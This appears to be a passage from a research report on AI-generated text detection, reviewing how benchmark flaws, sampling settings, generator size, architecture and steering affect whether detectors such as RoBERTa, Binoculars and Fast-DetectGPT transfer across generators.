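Bhattacharjee (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, asked chatbots whether an AI or a human had written each TuringBench article. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) correctly identified about 90% of GPT-1's articles as AI-generated, and roughly 75% for XLM, XLNet, Transformer-XL and the smallest Grover. For most of the other generators, it identified fewer than half. It labelled only about 4% of the human articles as AI-generated, but was undecided about many of them.

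GPT-4 correctly labelled 97% to 100% of each generator's articles as AI-generated. But it also gave that label to over 95% of the human articles, so it was not a useful detector on this benchmark.

Newer articles were no easier to detect. When ChatGPT wrote 2,000 new stories from headlines in the same sources and was then tested on them, it identified 2 as machine-written. GPT-4 identified about 38%. The best chatbots have since become much better at this, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the 2026 comparison by Yuan and colleagues show.

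GPT-4 raised false alarms mainly on TuringBench's human articles. It made almost no mistakes on human articles from the New York Times or on film reviews, and it did very well on human tweets. Bhattacharjee suspects that the TuringBench articles caused the errors, because they are noisier than the New York Times ones and contain stray characters, probably left over from scraping.

The cleaning may have made this worse. CNN was one of the main sources of human articles, and deleting "CNN" everywhere turns "the senator told CNN on Tuesday" into "the senator told on Tuesday". A reader looking for signs of a machine might well take the missing word as one. This could help explain why Mechanical Turk workers, shown a FAIR_wmt20 article next to a human one, picked the right one only 28% of the time. With only 50 articles per generator, though, that figure could be partly chance.

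Bhattacharjee also suspects a problem with the GPT-3 texts, which puts both of the benchmark's "most human-like" generators in doubt. Within the GPT family, larger models fooled ChatGPT more often, except for GPT-3, the largest. A classifier trained on the GPT-3 texts also behaved oddly.

### Do better datasets give different answers?

In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) asked whether detectors that score up to 99.9% are really that good or whether poor-quality datasets make the tests easy. They ran three detectors on 1,000 texts from each of more than a dozen collections, which included OpenAI's public set of GPT-2 output but not TuringBench. On the GPT-2 set, a finetuned DeBERTa model had an F1 of 0.97, Binoculars 0.50 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.41. Zero-shot detectors can therefore fail on GPT-2 text that has never been through TuringBench's cleaning, so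 the benchmark's flaws are not the whole reason for their poor scores on it.

They also propose ways to check a dataset before trusting it. One is to replace words with synonyms in both the human and the machine texts, then measure how far each text's vector moves in a language model's internal representation. If one class moves much further than the other, the two differ in some easily recognised way. This gap looks much larger in HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers, than in most of the English collections they tested, and the finetuned detector's F1 on HC3 was 0.998.

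*Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (2025) found leftovers of the generation process in a newer benchmark, DetectRL, including passages where the model had refused the task. These leftovers affected the benchmark's scores and made a detector trained on it easier to attack. In the initial results, they didn't change how well a trained RoBERTa generalised to other data. Because DetectRL holds more than 50,000 texts, the researchers cleaned it mainly with automatic pattern matching, and they expect some leftovers to remain.

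TuringBench's newest generator dates from 2020, and cleaning the data can't fix that. *OpenTuringBench*, which borrows the original's name and two tasks, was partly a response to its age.

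## How does the sampling method decide whether a detector transfers?

Neither TuringBench paper states its generators' sampling settings. Depending on those settings, a detector can catch nearly all of a model's text or almost none of it. One of OpenAI's detectors scored 99% on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 but 50%, no better than guessing, on pure samples from the same model.

### Two opposite traces

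Text generated by pure sampling is more surprising to a language model than human writing because of exposure bias, the build-up of small errors as a generator continues its own output. Zellers and colleagues plotted Grover's perplexity at each position in an article. Pure samples had higher perplexity than human articles, and the gap widened as the articles went on. With top-p sampling at p = 0.96, perplexity was lower and grew less.

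Top-k and top-p sampling cut off improbable tokens, so the resulting text can be less surprising than human writing. Clark, Radford and Wu, in notes on OpenAI's GPT-2 dataset, report that GPT-2's pure samples were less probable than real web pages, while its top-k 40 samples were more probable. Using a likelihood detector therefore requires knowing which side of the threshold machine text falls on, as well as where to set the threshold.

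Truncation also changes simple word counts. Clark and colleagues found that truncated text used too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, which are more generic. For text from the largest GPT-2 model, OpenAI's word-count classifier was 93% accurate on top-k samples and 74% accurate on pure samples.

Both traces are still present in newer models. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts from RAID, a large detection benchmark, and had Meta's Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each under 37 settings. The table gives average perplexities for some of these settings. A repetition penalty, which CTRL also uses, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

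| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Human | 14.3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 19.1 |
| Pure sampling | 38.1 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.6 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 |

These averages are noisy, probably because a few very odd texts can dominate them. For example, top-k sampling averages 16.0 at k = 50 but 9.6 at k = 75. Still, human text falls in the middle, and top-p sampling crosses the human level between p = 0.9 and p = 0.95.

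### Why the missing tail is visible

Text generated with truncated sampling can still be detected when it matches the human average, because it lacks the occasional very improbable token. Zellers and colleagues argue briefly that this absence is strong evidence of machine generation in a long text.

If the model describes human writing well, a person's next word falls inside the top-p set with probability of about p. For a text of n tokens, the chance that every one of them falls inside is then

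$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tokens inside})\approx p^n$$

With p = 0.96 and n = 200, the chance that a person's text stays entirely inside the top-p set is about 0.0003. A person writing 200 tokens should choose about eight from outside the set, while top-p sampling never does. For a text of only 20 tokens, the chance of staying inside is 0.44, so truncation leaves little evidence in short passages.

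Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence: a writer is equally likely to choose a token outside the set at every position, whatever came before. In practice, the writer of an article full of obscure names does so often, while the writer of a formulaic one may hardly do so at all, so more human texts stay inside the set than the formula implies. The set's total probability also usually exceeds p, because a single very likely token, such as "States" after "the United", can exceed p by itself. Both effects make 0.0003 too low, perhaps by a lot, but the chance generally still shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

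To use this trace directly, a detector would have to identify where the generator's tail began. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is why BERT did worse than Grover at detecting Grover's text. The generator computes the top-p set from its own probabilities, and a model with different probabilities puts the boundary elsewhere. Some tokens that are likely under Grover will be unlikely under the other model, which makes the boundary less distinct.

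Their evidence comes from varying p. Detection was hardest at values of roughly 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the detector (a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.92 to 0.96). It was easier at higher values, which let in more strange tokens, and at lower values, which cut off more of the tail. The hardest value for BERT-Large was considerably lower than for Grover-Large, a detector of about the same size. Cutting more of the tail apparently gave BERT little extra information.

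This explanation is plausible for detectors trained on 5,000 generated examples. It can't apply to all detectors, since OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors reached about 96% accuracy on top-p text from GPT-2.

### People notice the other trace

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared people with finetuned BERT detectors on text from the 774M GPT-2. The passages were 192 tokens long, and each generated one began from a single word of human text. The BERT detectors, one for each sampling method, were 88% accurate on top-k 40 text, 81% on top-p 0.96 and 79% on pure samples. University students who had first gone through ten examples together scored 64%, 77% and 71% respectively.

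Top-k text was the easiest for BERT to detect and the hardest for people. The order of the other two methods is less certain for the students, because the test had only 50 generated passages per method, and Ippolito and colleagues treat those two as equally difficult. Their explanation is that people notice errors of meaning, which come from unlikely tokens, but can't tell when a text uses common words slightly too often. In one passage, the students caught a claim that Atlanta was the information hub of the nation's capital. With top-k, the 500 most common tokens held 80% of the probability at the first generated position, compared with at least 1,100 tokens for human text and the other sampling methods.

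A top-k generator given no opening word always starts with one of the same 40 tokens, so a detector could classify two-token passages with about 90% accuracy. Starting the passages with one word of human text reduced accuracy to about 65%. A benchmark whose generators start without a prompt can therefore make top-k detection look easier than it is in practice.

Developers who choose a sampling method because readers like its output may therefore make automatic detection easier. Ippolito and colleagues expected top-p text to show the same trace when developers lower p to make the text more fluent.

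### OpenAI's transfer matrix

Solaiman and colleagues ran the largest early experiment on transfer between sampling methods. They finetuned a separate RoBERTa-large detector for each combination of the four GPT-2 sizes and three sampling methods, then tested all 12 detectors on all 12 kinds of text. The sampling methods were pure sampling, top-k with k = 40, and top-p with p drawn at random between 0.8 and 1 for each sample. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the detectors on text from the smallest and largest models. Half of each test set was human-written, so guessing gives 50%.

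| Training text | Pure, 124M | Pure, 1.5B | Top-k, 124M | Top-k, 1.5B | Top-p, 124M | Top-p, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, 124M | 99.2 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 50.2 | 94.8 | 56.1 |
| Pure, 774M | 99.2 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 66.2 | 98.7 | 75.6 |
| Top-k, 774M | 50.8 | 50.5 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| Top-k, 1.5B | 50.5 | 50.2 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Top-p, 774M | 98.0 | 93.4 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 95.7 |
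| Top-p, 1.5B | 96.7 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

All four detectors trained on top-k text scored between 50% and 53% on pure samples from every size of GPT-2, but they weren't guessing at random. The top-k detector in the fourth row was 99% accurate at telling top-k text from human text, so it must have labelled at least 98% of the human texts correctly. If the pure-sample test used the same human texts, its 50% score there means it caught at most about 2% of the pure samples. It had learned to recognise top-k text and labelled almost everything else human.

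Transfer in the other direction was better. The detector trained on pure samples from the 774M model caught most top-k text from the smallest GPT-2, although its accuracy fell to 66% on the largest. (Larger generators were harder to detect in general.)

Training on top-p text gave by far the most dependable detectors. The one in the last row scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on all 12 kinds of text. Part of the reason may be that its training set mixed different values of p. A p of 0.8 removes up to a fifth of the probability at each step, while a p close to 1 is almost pure sampling, so the detector saw both truncated and nearly untruncated text. OpenAI didn't train a detector on a single fixed p, so the results can't separate the benefit of top-p sampling from the benefit of varying p.

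Ippolito and colleagues did use a fixed p of 0.96, and their results suggest that variety isn't the whole explanation. The table shows the accuracy of their BERT detectors in percent.

| Training text | Top-k | Top-p | Pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Top-p | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Pure | 47.8 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |

The top-p detector lost only a few points on the other two methods. It did better than the detector trained on the mixture on top-p and pure text, and slightly better on average. The mean probability it gave to text being machine-generated stayed near 50% on every balanced test set, as it should. For the detector trained on pure samples, that mean dropped to 7% on the set with top-k text, so it rated nearly everything there as very likely human.

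Solaiman and colleagues had more success with mixtures, finding that training on several sampling methods raised accuracy and helped with text from finetuned generators. The public version of their detector, OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, was trained on a mixture of pure and top-p samples. This makes its failure in the TuringBench studies harder to explain. If those generators had used ordinary top-k sampling, the matrix suggests that a detector with this training should have worked on their text. Sampling could still be the cause if the settings were more unusual. Otherwise, something else about the texts must have contributed.

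### A reversed signal

The BERT detector trained on top-k text scored 43.8% on pure samples, which is worse than guessing. It flagged human texts as machine-generated about 12 percentage points more often than it flagged machine texts. *Feature-based detection of automated language models* (Fröhling and Zubiaga, 2021) found a much stronger version of this effect across three generator families.

Their detector is a small neural network trained from scratch on hand-chosen features such as the share of very common words, repetition between neighbouring sentences, and how a text refers back to people and things. It is neither zero-shot nor finetuned as this report uses those terms. The machine texts came from the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, each with both pure sampling and top-k sampling (k = 40), from GPT-3 with top-p sampling (p = 0.85), and from the largest Grover model with top-p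 sampling (p = 0.94). The table gives AUCs.

| Training text | GPT-2 small, pure | GPT-2 XL, pure | GPT-2 small, top-k | GPT-2 XL, top-k | GPT-3, top-p | Grover, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pure | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 XL, pure | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 small, top-k | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 XL, top-k | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
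| GPT-3, top-p | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Grover, top-p | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The detector trained on top-k text from GPT-2 XL has an AUC of 0.93 on that text and 0.22 on pure samples from the small GPT-2. On the pure samples, it still picks up a difference between human and machine text but tends to rank them in the wrong order. It gives a randomly chosen human text a higher machine score than a randomly chosen pure sample 78% of the time, so reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.78.

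A detector trained on top-k text learns, for example, that a high share of common words suggests machine text. Pure samples contain even more rare words than human writing, so by this measure they look more human than human text does. Reversing the detector's scores would help only if you already knew that the text came from pure sampling.

The detectors trained on GPT-3 and Grover both learned from truncated text, and both transfer far better to another family's truncated text than to its pure samples. The GPT-3 detector scores 0.82 on the small GPT-2 with top-k sampling and 0.23 with pure sampling, and Grover's detector scores similarly. Truncation doesn't guarantee transfer, though, since the detector trained on top-k GPT-2 XL text does hardly better than chance on GPT-3 and Grover.

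The accuracy figures in the same experiment seem inconsistent. The detector trained on top-k GPT-2 XL was 90.8% accurate on top-k text from the small model, so it must have labelled at least 82% of the human texts correctly. With the same human texts, its accuracy on any other machine texts couldn't fall below 41%, but the study reports 29% on pure samples. Perhaps the features were rescaled separately for each test set, which would also change the scores of the human texts. The direction of the reversal agrees with what Ippolito and colleagues found, but its exact size is doubtful.

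Fröhling and Zubiaga also trained one detector on all six sources together. Its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on GPT-2 text and was 0.64 on Grover, compared with 0.69 for the detector trained on Grover alone. On GPT-3, its accuracy was 0.51 and its AUC 0.59, while the detector trained on GPT-3 alone had reached an accuracy of 0.78. With about 400 test texts, an accuracy of 0.51 is indistinguishable from guessing. Fröhling and Zubiaga call the combined detector "surprisingly robust", with strong results on GPT-3 and Grover, especially in a version without one group of features. That claim doesn't hold for the full detector, although "robust" is a better description of its GPT-2 results.

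They suspected that a single classifier might not handle all sampling methods, and proposed combining several specialised ones. OpenAI's matrix suggests that the limitation lay in their features. Names and references worked better on pure samples, while vocabulary measures worked better on top-k text, but a finetuned RoBERTa can apparently learn both kinds of pattern at once.

### Reading the settings from the text

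If sampling leaves such a strong trace, we should be able to work out a generator's settings from its output. *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) tested this by generating news articles with Grover under known settings and training classifiers to predict which setting had produced each one.

The best classifier correctly identified which of three values of p had been used (0.95, 0.85 or 0.75) 70% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. When the values were closer together, at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, it was right 55% of the time. Values of k were about as easy to distinguish, with 64% accuracy for 10, 30 and 50. The best classifier identified the size of the Grover model only 44% of the time.

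A classifier that ignored word order came within a point or so of the best result on most of these tasks, so the sampling method shows mostly in which words appear and how often. This helps explain why detectors pick it up so readily. The pattern is easy to learn, and the training loss doesn't penalize a detector for relying on it, even though another sampling method would change it. However, the classifiers had tens of thousands of labelled articles from one known family, so the results don't mean that anyone could infer p from a text by an unknown generator.

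### Sampling with current models

Dubois and colleagues gave zero-shot detectors favourable conditions by using the generator, Llama-3.2-3B, as one scoring model and its instruction-tuned version as the other. The detectors still failed under some settings, as these AUCs show.

| Generator's setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
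| Temperature 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.954 | 0.866 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 0.016 | 0.477 |

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 1.1 takes Binoculars from almost always right to almost always wrong. This is unsurprising given the formulas, since both detectors flag text whose tokens are more likely than expected. A temperature above 1 makes the sampled tokens less likely than expected, and so does a repetition penalty, because the tokens it suppresses are often the likely ones.

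Dubois and colleagues point instead to disagreement between the two scoring models, which was strongly correlated with failure across the settings. The odd text may cause this disagreement. In Binoculars' formula, greater disagreement increases the denominator, which on its own would make a text more likely to be classified as machine-generated.

One suggested remedy is to give Binoculars a second threshold, so that it also flags texts with unusually high scores and treats only those in the middle as human. This might work when the AUC is close to 0, because the human and machine scores are still well separated. It wouldn't help Fast-DetectGPT at a repetition penalty of 1.05, where the two sets of scores overlap almost completely. A second threshold would also wrongly flag some human writers whose prose is unusually surprising. Another remedy, averaging the scoring model's probabilities over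 all 37 settings, helped slightly where the detectors already worked and did little where they failed.

The failure at a temperature of 1.2 matters less than the one at a repetition penalty of 1.05, because any reader would notice that the model's output is fragments of code and random words. With the repetition penalty, the sample that Dubois and colleagues print reads mostly like an ordinary research abstract, though it contains an invented word, "constraintigraph". Standard software for running open models offers this penalty as a setting, so someone could defeat both detectors without intending to.

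Finetuned detectors were much more accurate on the same texts if their training covered the right sampling settings. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base in percent, averaged over the settings in each group.

| Training text | Top-k | Top-p | Pure | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 95 | 95 | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Top-p | 89 | 93 | 77 | 61 | 65 |
| Pure | 92 | 87 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
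| Temperature above 1 | 54 | 52 | 61 | 95 | 88 |
| Repetition penalty | 60 | 57 | 70 | 98 | 96 |
| Mixture of all settings | 95 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 98 |

Here the pure samples were the best single source of training text, whereas in OpenAI's matrix top-p samples were. The difference may arise because Dubois and colleagues went down to p = 0.3, which produces very repetitive text, while OpenAI stayed at 0.8 or above. In both studies, a detector transferred best when its training texts were fairly close to human writing, and worst when they were extreme. A detector trained on gibberish can succeed by looking for gibberish, and it then labels any fluent text as human.

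The mixture, which covered many sampling methods, scored at least 95% on every setting. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%, so covering many sampling methods did not make the detector robust to a change in the human texts.

All the generated texts came from one small base model. An instruction-tuned model usually concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, so a temperature of 1.1 might affect its text much less. The reversal in Binoculars may therefore be milder for instruction-tuned models, but the experiment doesn't test this.

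Some newer training sets deliberately vary the sampling settings. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) picks one of four presets at random for each batch of prompts, ranging from greedy decoding to a "highly creative" preset with temperature 1, p = 0.95 and k = 30. Even the "highly creative" preset cuts off the tail with both p and k. None of the four uses pure sampling, a temperature above 1 or a repetition penalty, so the training texts cover different degrees of truncation but largely leave out the opposite trace.

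## What difference do the generator's size, architecture and steering make?

Generators with the same sampling settings can still differ in size, architecture and training text, and their users may steer them or train them further. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the sampling method fixed and varied the model. They used 13 models: GPT-1, the four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, GPT-J, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each model continued the first 20 tokens of 5,000 human texts to a length of about 120 tokens, using top-p sampling at p = 0.96. Pu and colleagues then finetuned the bidirectional model ELECTRA separately on each generator's text and tested each resulting detector on all the other generators. They did this for news, film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

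They measured transfer by an accuracy gap. Let $D_M$ be the detector trained on generator M, and let $\text{Acc}_N$ be accuracy on a balanced test set with text from generator N. Then

$$\text{Gap}_N^{D_M}=\text{Acc}_N(D_N)-\text{Acc}_N(D_M)$$

The gap is the accuracy lost on N's text by training a detector on M instead of N. If N's text is hard for every detector, both accuracies fall and the gap stays small, so it measures transfer rather than difficulty. A negative gap means the detector trained on M did better on N's text than the one trained on N.

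### Size

The table gives the gaps in percentage points for four pairs of related models. Pu and colleagues treat GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a pair, though these aren't two sizes of one model, because both come from OpenAI and their results were closely related.

| Smaller and larger model | News, small to large | News, large to small | Reviews, small to large | Reviews, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
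| GPT-2 774M and 1.5B | −4.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.0 | 2.2 | −2.3 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.1 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Detectors trained on the smaller model of each pair transferred well to the larger one. Pu and colleagues call the smaller models "medium-size" and suggest that their mistakes are similar to those of the larger models but more varied.

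The two directions are not fully independent, because both compare the same two detectors. In the first row, the detector trained on the 774M GPT-2 beat the one trained on the 1.5B model on both models' news text, by 4.4 points on the larger model's and 4.9 on the smaller model's. In all three true size families, the detector trained on the smaller model won or roughly tied on both models' text. This fits the idea that smaller models make a wider range of mistakes, but text from the larger model may also be harder to learn from when a detector gets one pass over 4,000 examples. Each test set held about 1,000 texts, so gaps of a point or two could be noise.

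OpenAI warned in 2019 that training a detector on small GPT-2 models makes large ones harder to detect. In the top-p part of Solaiman and colleagues' transfer matrix, the detector trained on the 1.5B model was 96.0% accurate on that model's text. The detector trained on the 124M model was 16.7 points less accurate on the same text, at 79.3%, but the one trained on the 774M model was only 0.3 points less accurate, at 95.7%.

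So the two findings mostly agree. The pairs in the table differ in size by a factor of about two, while OpenAI's smallest and largest models differ by a factor of twelve. Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov (2022) report results for size differences in between in *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection*. They trained six detectors on each size of GPT-2 and measured how much accuracy fell on text from larger sizes. The table below shows the average fall in percentage points.

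| Trained on | Tested on 355M | Tested on 774M | Tested on 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 11.6 | 18.2 | 26.5 |
| 355M | | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 774M | | | 2.1 |

These drops are measured from the detector's accuracy on the model it was trained on, so a small part of them comes from larger models' text being harder to detect. When Pagnoni and colleagues trained and tested a detector on the same generator's text, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the smallest GPT-2 to 95.9% on the largest and 92.8% on GPT-3. The curve they fitted to six generators falls by about 2% of its value for every tenfold increase in parameters.

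Studies disagree about how well detectors trained on a larger model's text work on text from smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues and Pagnoni and colleagues both found that detectors trained on the 1.5B GPT-2 lost almost nothing on smaller sizes, whereas Pu and colleagues' detectors lost up to 5 points. The amount of training text is a likely reason, since OpenAI's public dataset has 250,000 generated texts per model. With that many examples, a detector can probably learn a large model's subtler patterns, which also occur in smaller models' text.

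An experiment by Bakhtin and colleagues suggests that detectors transfer poorly to a generator seven times larger, at least on short passages. They trained detectors on output from a generator with 203 million parameters, then tested them on output from one with 1.4 billion, trained on the same news collection. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 65.4% for a left-to-right detector and from 94.1% to 64.7% for a bidirectional one. They didn't train a detector on the larger generator, so it isn't clear how much of this loss is a failure of transfer. Only 20 to 40 tokens of each text were machine-written, which gives a detector little evidence whatever the generator.

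### Pooling the generators

No single detector in Pu and colleagues' experiment worked on all 13 generators, so they tried letting all 13 detectors vote, and they also trained a new detector on a mixture of text from every generator. To see whether text from the larger model of each pair in the first table was needed, they then removed it from the mixture. The table gives accuracy on news in percent.

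| Detector | Average of 13 | Worst generator | GPT-4 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of all 13 detectors | 81.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of all 13 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| Without GPT-4, LLaMA 13B, GPT-Neo 2.7B, GPT-2 1.5B | 88.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| Without both LLaMA models | 91.6 | 80.8 | 93.2 | 80.8 |
| Without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 83.5 |

Voting fails because most of the 13 detectors miss GPT-4 text and outvote the few that catch it. The mixture works much better, and removing the larger model of each pair lowers accuracy on GPT-4 text by only 2.3 points. Leaving out the larger models could save money, since collecting the GPT-4 texts cost about $450.

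But leaving models out of the training data works only if a close relative of each one stays in. When trained without GPT-3 and GPT-4 text, the mixed detector was 42.7% accurate on GPT-4's news, flagging human articles about 15 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. Its accuracy on film reviews was 62.8%. LLaMA was far less isolated from the other models, since a detector trained without LLaMA text still identified it with over 80% accuracy.

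Size is only one possible reason for GPT-3 and GPT-4's isolation. They were also the only instruction-tuned generators of the 13, since the GPT-3 in this experiment was text-davinci-003, a later version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning is probably not the whole explanation, though. Pagnoni and colleagues appear to have used the original GPT-3, which was not instruction-tuned, and a RoBERTa detector trained on the largest of their other generators was still only 64.8% accurate on GPT-3's text.

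### Architecture and training text

Grover ought to help separate the effects of architecture and training text, because it shares GPT-2's architecture but was trained only on news. A detector trained on GPT-2 should work about equally well on both generators if it mainly picks up on the effects of architecture, but better on GPT-2 if it mainly picks up on those of the training text.

Uchendu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on the GPT-2 and Grover articles in TuringBench. For generators with 124M parameters, its F1 was 0.56 on GPT-2 and 0.84 on Grover. At 355M it was 0.47 and 0.60, and at 1.5B it was 0.42 on both. Although the detector was trained on GPT-2 text, it did worse on GPT-2 than on Grover at the two smaller sizes and no better at the largest. Grover's articles were more than twice as long as GPT-2's, which may explain the difference. This comparison can't separate the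 effect of length from that of the generator family, but it shows that generators with the same architecture and size can get very different scores.

Bakhtin and colleagues changed one thing at a time. To vary architecture, they trained a small transformer and a convolutional network on the same Wikipedia articles. A convolutional network is an older design that predicts each word from a fixed window of preceding words. The two generators predicted Wikipedia text about equally well, with perplexities of 33.5 and 35.4. On the transformer's text, the detector trained on that generator was 87.9% accurate, and the detector trained on the convolutional network was 81.2% accurate. On the convolutional network's text, the matching detector scored 92.9% and the other 86.5%. By Pu and colleagues' measure, the gaps are 6.7 and 6.4 points.

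Bakhtin and colleagues put the second loss at only 1.4 points because they compare the transformer-trained detector's 86.5% with its own 87.9% on the transformer. That comparison leaves out most of the loss, since the convolutional network's text was easier to detect.

The generators share an architecture but differ in their training text, which is fiction, news or Wikipedia. The table gives the detectors' accuracy in percent.

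| Detector's training collection | Tested on books | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| News | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

The gaps here range from 11 to 31 points, far larger than those from a change of architecture. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that detectors are robust to a new architecture but sensitive to the generator's training text.

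The second half of that conclusion is less well supported than the first, because changing the collection in this experiment also changes the human texts. A detector trained on novels and tested on news has to classify unfamiliar human writing as well as text from a generator with a different style. A cleaner test would keep the human articles and the prompts fixed and change only the generator's training text.

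Another of their results suggests that a detector with broad enough training loses little accuracy when the generator was trained on text new to the detector. They trained detectors on all three collections together and tested them on the smallest GPT-2, whose training text, WebText, was new to them, as were the human web pages in the test. Accuracy was 82% for the left-to-right detector and 86% for the bidirectional one. It fell to about 73% for both on the next larger GPT-2, so the generator's size again seems to have mattered.

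Nearly all current generators use some version of the transformer, but their training differs enough to affect detection. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) reports tests of detectors trained on text from seven models in the Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Solar families. Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama text, while detectors transferred more consistently between the other models. Accuracy dropped most when the kind of text changed. The accuracy of a detector trained on scientific abstracts could be as low as 57% on news, even when the same model generated both.

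Xia and colleagues tested whether 80 features of grammar and style could explain detection accuracy. For each feature, they measured how much the difference between human and machine text changed from the training set to the test set, and whether this change correlated with accuracy. For transfer between models, the strongest overall correlation was 0.42, for past-tense verbs, so this feature accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The strongest feature for their other detector was the pronoun "it", so even two detectors trained on the same texts seem to rely on different features.

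### Steered generators: PPLM and CTRL

PPLM changes GPT-2's internal activations during generation, so comparing it with plain GPT-2 in TuringBench should show the effect of steering. Uchendu and colleagues used PPLM to steer the 124M GPT-2 towards a list of political words. The table compares the steered model with the same model unsteered, with another unsteered GPT-2 that they ran with different software, and with CTRL. Word counts are averages from before the test articles were halved, and the other figures are F1 scores.

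| Generator | Words | GPT-2 detector, off the shelf | GLTR | BERT, retrained | RoBERTa, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 119 | 0.560 | 0.508 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| PPLM on GPT-2 small | 189 | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| GPT-2_PyTorch | 179 | 0.510 | 0.718 | 0.988 | 0.844 |
| CTRL | 398 | 0.383 | 0.880 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Steered text was considerably easier for the retrained detectors to identify, but no easier for the GPT-2 detector. This is consistent with steering leaving a new trace, such as an excess of political words, that only a detector trained on PPLM's output could learn.

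The third row makes that explanation doubtful. GPT-2_PyTorch was not steered, but its articles were nearly as long as PPLM's. BERT detected them even better than PPLM's, and RoBERTa detected them much better than GPT-2 small's. Longer articles could therefore account for most of PPLM's apparent disadvantage. Sampling could also account for it, because PPLM's developers used top-k sampling with k = 10, which makes text easier for a detector trained on such text to recognise. But Uchendu and colleagues don't give the settings for any of these generators. Running PPLM with its steering strength at zero, at the same length and with the same sampling, would show how much the steering contributes.

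CTRL is the most extreme case in the table. Retrained detectors were almost perfect, while the GPT-2 detector classified most of CTRL's articles as human-written.

Length is a weaker explanation here. In training, CTRL's articles averaged 398 words and the human ones 233. After halving, CTRL's averaged about 199 words, shorter than a typical human article in training. A detector that had learned to label long articles as machine-written would have missed most of them, so BERT and RoBERTa must have learned something else.

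CTRL's repetition penalty, which should make words recur unusually rarely, is a plausible explanation. A detector trained on ordinary GPT-2 samples would not have learned to treat rare repetition as a sign of machine-generated text.

Dubois and colleagues found that detectors trained on repetition-penalty text transfer poorly to ordinary truncated text, and vice versa. Their results apply only loosely to CTRL, because they added the penalty to ordinary sampling, which made the text much more surprising than human writing, whereas CTRL's near-greedy method should make it less surprising. TuringBench's cleaning also deleted immediately repeated words from every generator's output, which removed some of the contrast between CTRL and the others.

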